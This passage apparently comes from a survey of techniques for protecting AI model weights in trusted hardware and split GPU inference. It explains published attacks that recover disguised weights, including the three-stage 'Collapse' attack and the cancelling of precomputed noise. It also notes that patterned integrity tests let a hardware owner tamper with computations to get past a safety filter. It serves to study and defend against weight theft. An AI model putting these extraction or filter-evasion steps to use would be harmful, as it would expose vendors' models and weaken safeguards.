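- the attacker has the public model from which the vendor started, which existing fingerprinting methods can identify
- the attacker has at least four differently disguised versions of the same weights
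- the attacker can collect labelled examples of the task, up to 1% of the original training set, by querying the model.

An attacker can often get several disguised versions of the same weights, because some schemes change the disguise every few rounds to prevent anyone from learning it gradually. Zhou and colleagues point out that this can backfire, since each change gives the attacker another version to work from.

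The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker works out which columns in one version correspond to which columns in another. The test is to take 32 columns from each version and count the independent directions among all 64. If both groups come from the same original columns and the masks have rank 2, the count is 36, with 32 directions for the columns and 2 for each mask. Every mismatched column adds 1. The attacker swaps columns until the count falls to 36, then uses the same test to pair them one by one.
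2. The attacker removes the low-rank masks. The masks in two versions occupy only four directions between them, and those directions are present in every group of columns. Comparing two groups reveals them, and the attacker discards whatever lies along them. Another pair of versions, with different masks, supplies what this throws away. The result is (W + S)D in an unknown order.
3. The attacker matches the columns to the public model by direction and estimates each column's scale. Weights that differ unusually from their public counterparts probably contain the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Training on the labelled examples corrects most of the remaining errors.

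Zhou and colleagues ran the attack on four models, with between 86 million and 1.54 billion weights, in ten combinations of model and task. They tested five published schemes and the full combined form:

| What the attacker uses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The undisguised weights | 91% |
| The disguised weights, after Collapse | 90% to 91%, depending on the scheme |
| The public model and the labelled examples only | 63% |
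| The disguised weights as they are, with the labelled examples | 40% to 41% |

The disguises work against someone who tries to use the weights as they are, but they provided almost no protection against Collapse. Each accuracy figure comes from a single run, but in all 60 tests the copy's accuracy was within three percentage points of what full access would have given.

All the tasks involved choosing between fixed categories, and none involved writing text. The third stage would not work as described on a model that its vendor trained from scratch, because no related public model exists.

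Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger disguise. Each column that the GPU receives is a mixture of two original columns, so none of the released arrows points in an original direction. The protected area also mixes the rows of W and makes a matching change to X to keep the answer correct. This method takes 903 milliseconds for one block of BERT, about the same as ArrowCloak's 923.

Against the new disguise, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62%, about what the attacker could get without the weights. On one sentiment task, though, the copy of a small Qwen model scored 67%, compared with 51% for an attacker without the weights. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse unchanged and warn that nobody has yet tried an attack adapted to the new disguise. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack that inspired it, but Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak a year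 later.

The scheme for image models proposed in *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) may have a similar weakness. These models slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across a picture. The scheme subtracts a secret combination of random kernels from each real one, adds decoys and shuffles the result. The paper reports that this reduces existing attacks to guesswork. But its algorithm subtracts the same combination from every kernel in a layer, so an attacker can cancel it out by subtracting one disguised kernel from another. If weights of 7 and 4 become −3 and −6, their difference is still 3. The paper also claims that the scheme adds 16% less delay than others with comparable protection, but this number is doubtful because the abstract still contains a note to replace it with the real figure.

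### Noise that repeats

A split system may also have to hide the inputs and results of each layer, because someone who knows enough of both can solve for the weights W. Some systems add secret noise m to an input x. The GPU returns (x + m)W, and the protected area subtracts mW. If the noise were new each time, the protected area would have to do as much work to calculate mW as the GPU did for its multiplication.

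Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, examine the usual shortcut. The protected area stores a few noise vectors along with their effects on the result, and makes new noise by combining them in random proportions. Suppose the stored vectors are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Any combination has the form (a, b, 2a + b), so the third number always equals twice the first plus the second. If an attacker takes a masked input and subtracts twice the first number and once the second from the third, the noise disappears:

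(x₃ + 2a + b) − 2(x₁ + a) − (x₂ + b) = x₃ − 2x₁ − x₂.

The attacker doesn't know the stored vectors at first but can work out the pattern from many masked inputs. Saini and colleagues used this to recover the secret permutations of a layer in the 8-billion-weight Llama-3 in about six minutes. They found that the method also works at the scale of a 405-billion-weight model. Unlike ArrowMatch and Collapse, the method doesn't need a public version of the model.

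The same shortcut weakens checks on whether the GPU's calculations are correct. An owner might alter those calculations to get past a safety filter, for example. Some systems try to detect this by mixing in test inputs for which the protected area already has the answers. They make each test by combining about ten stored ones, so the tests follow a pattern too. An attacker who recognises the pattern can answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else.

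### Amulet's claim of perfect secrecy

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, December 2025) makes the much stronger claim that, under the scheme of the same name, the GPU's owner learns nothing about the weights, however many questions the owner asks.

Amulet uses dense random matrices instead of light changes to each column. Let A, B and C be secret random matrices. The GPU receives the input X as AXB and the weights W as B⁻¹WC, where B⁻¹ is the inverse of B. When the GPU multiplies them, B and B⁻¹ cancel, leaving AXWC. The next layer's masked weights start with C⁻¹, so the masks keep cancelling from one layer to the next. Masking the weights is computationally intensive, but the protected area does it only once, in advance. During a run, it only has to mask the input and unmask the final result.

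The functions between the multiplications need extra steps, because setting negative numbers to zero gives the wrong result on mixed numbers. Amulet supplies conversion matrices that turn the mixture into a shuffled and enlarged version of the real values. The GPU applies the function to these values and then mixes the result again.

The claim in mathematical form is

I(W; O₁, …, Oₜ) = 0,

where Oᵢ is everything the owner observes in run i and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The proof assumes that the TEE leaks nothing and that the secret matrices are independent and uniformly random, with new masks for the inputs and functions in every run. It doesn't cover what an attacker can learn from the model's answers.

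Even with those assumptions, the proof has gaps. It shows that any weights could have produced what the owner sees, but for the owner to learn nothing, all weights must be equally likely to have produced it. If the matrices were single numbers, the GPU would receive w′ = w × c / b, where b and c are random numbers between −1 and 1. Any w except 0 could give a result near 50, but w = 50 is far more likely to do so than w = 0.001. Drawing the masks differently would not fully repair the argument, because no uniform distribution exists over all invertible matrices of real numbers. Masks of this kind also never change the rank of W, so the owner can always learn the rank.

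The leak might be too small to matter. The conversion matrices look like a more promising target, because they contain the secret masks in scrambled form and the proof covers them in a few lines. Neither is a working attack, and nobody appears to have published one. Amulet may well be much harder to break than the lighter schemes, but its secrecy has not yet been proved in the way a one-time pad's has.

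Amulet's overhead is moderate. Models ran 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than without protection, but eight or nine times faster than entirely inside the TEE. The image model ResNet-152 grew from 223 MB to 677 MB. Preparing new masks for a run took 0.7 seconds with the smallest GPT-2 model. The device can do this while idle, but a model that writes text needs a run for every token, so a 100-token answer would take over a minute of preparation if each run used new masks.

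### Whole models in a phone's protected area

*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the existing disguises as either slow or insecure. A model kept wholly inside protected hardware needs no disguise, if the protected area can use a fast processor.

TZ-LLM, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, uses TrustZone to run a language model in protected hardware. A language model always uses its weights in the same order, so the system can load and decrypt the next ones while the processor works on the current ones. It takes protected memory as needed and releases it afterwards. It also lets the protected area temporarily use the AI chip through a driver of about 1,000 lines, while the phone's ordinary driver continues to manage scheduling and power. Moving the ordinary driver into the protected area would have added more than 60,000 lines, any of which might contain a flaw.

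Depending on the model and the task, TZ-LLM took on average 5% to 28% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected version that loaded its weights the same way. After that it was 1% to 5% slower. *ASGARD* describes another system that gives a phone's protected area access to a built-in accelerator, with almost no slowdown. Both slowdowns are far smaller than the 112-fold slowdown without an accelerator, which weakens the main argument for split inference on phones.

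Permission to use TrustZone is hard to get because phone makers mostly reserve it for themselves and their partners. A phone maker could use it to protect its own assistant, but an ordinary app developer would need the maker's help.

### Whole models on protected GPUs

For larger models, the GPU itself can be part of the TEE. NVIDIA calls this confidential computing and offers it on its Hopper and Blackwell server GPUs. The vendor sends encrypted weights to a protected virtual machine and releases the key after attestation. The virtual machine then passes the weights to the GPU over an encrypted connection. The GPU blocks the rest of the computer from reading its memory. Liu and colleagues note that mature support is mostly limited to recent NVIDIA server chips, so this does not yet help a vendor whose customers have gaming PCs or laptops.

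The GPU computes with ordinary, decrypted weights, so the slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data on its way in and out. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries. The slowdown was close to zero for large models and long texts, which involve more computing for each byte transferred.

This makes it practical to ship a valuable model to a customer's own data centre. Saini and colleagues write that some companies want this because they fear exposing business secrets to competitors, and because sharing confidential data with an outside AI provider can create legal risks. In 2025, Google began offering its Gemini models on customers' premises, with support for confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs. The arrangement is meant to protect both the customer, whose data stays in the building,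 and Google, whose weights stay encrypted whenever they are outside the protected hardware.

How well it protects the weights depends on which of the customer's people is attacking:

| Attacker | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone who copies the server's disks | Gets only encrypted weights |
| An administrator, or malware, with full control of the operating system | Can't read the weights directly, but might exploit a flaw in the firmware or a leak through timing |
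| Someone who can attach equipment to the server's main memory | May be able to forge an attestation, as in TEE.fail, and receive the key on an unprotected machine |
| Someone who can probe the GPU's own memory | May be able to read decrypted weights |
| Someone who only asks questions | Gets no weights, but can train a surrogate model on the answers |

NVIDIA doesn't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the GPU's own memory is exposed to them because confidential computing protects data as it moves to the GPU but leaves the weights unencrypted in its memory, usually in large continuous blocks. *CloakLM* proposes breaking the weights into pieces and scattering them. The pieces remain readable, so an attacker who recorded all of them would still have to put them in order, as with a column permutation. Reaching the GPU's memory is harder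 than attaching a board to a memory slot, because manufacturers mount it in the same package as the GPU chip.

A vendor can reduce the risk of physical attack by choosing its customers. A bank with a contract, auditors and a known address has much more to lose by tampering with the hardware than an anonymous buyer of a phone app does, and the vendor may have only dozens of sites to inspect. The vendor can also encrypt each customer's weights with a different key, but every site runs the same weights, so a forged attestation at one site would still expose the whole model.

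Protected GPUs can also enforce limits on how customers use a model. If the vendor puts the content filter in the same protected virtual machine as the model, an administrator can't call the model without the filter or change the filter's threshold in memory. Attestation lets the vendor check that the filter is present before releasing the key.
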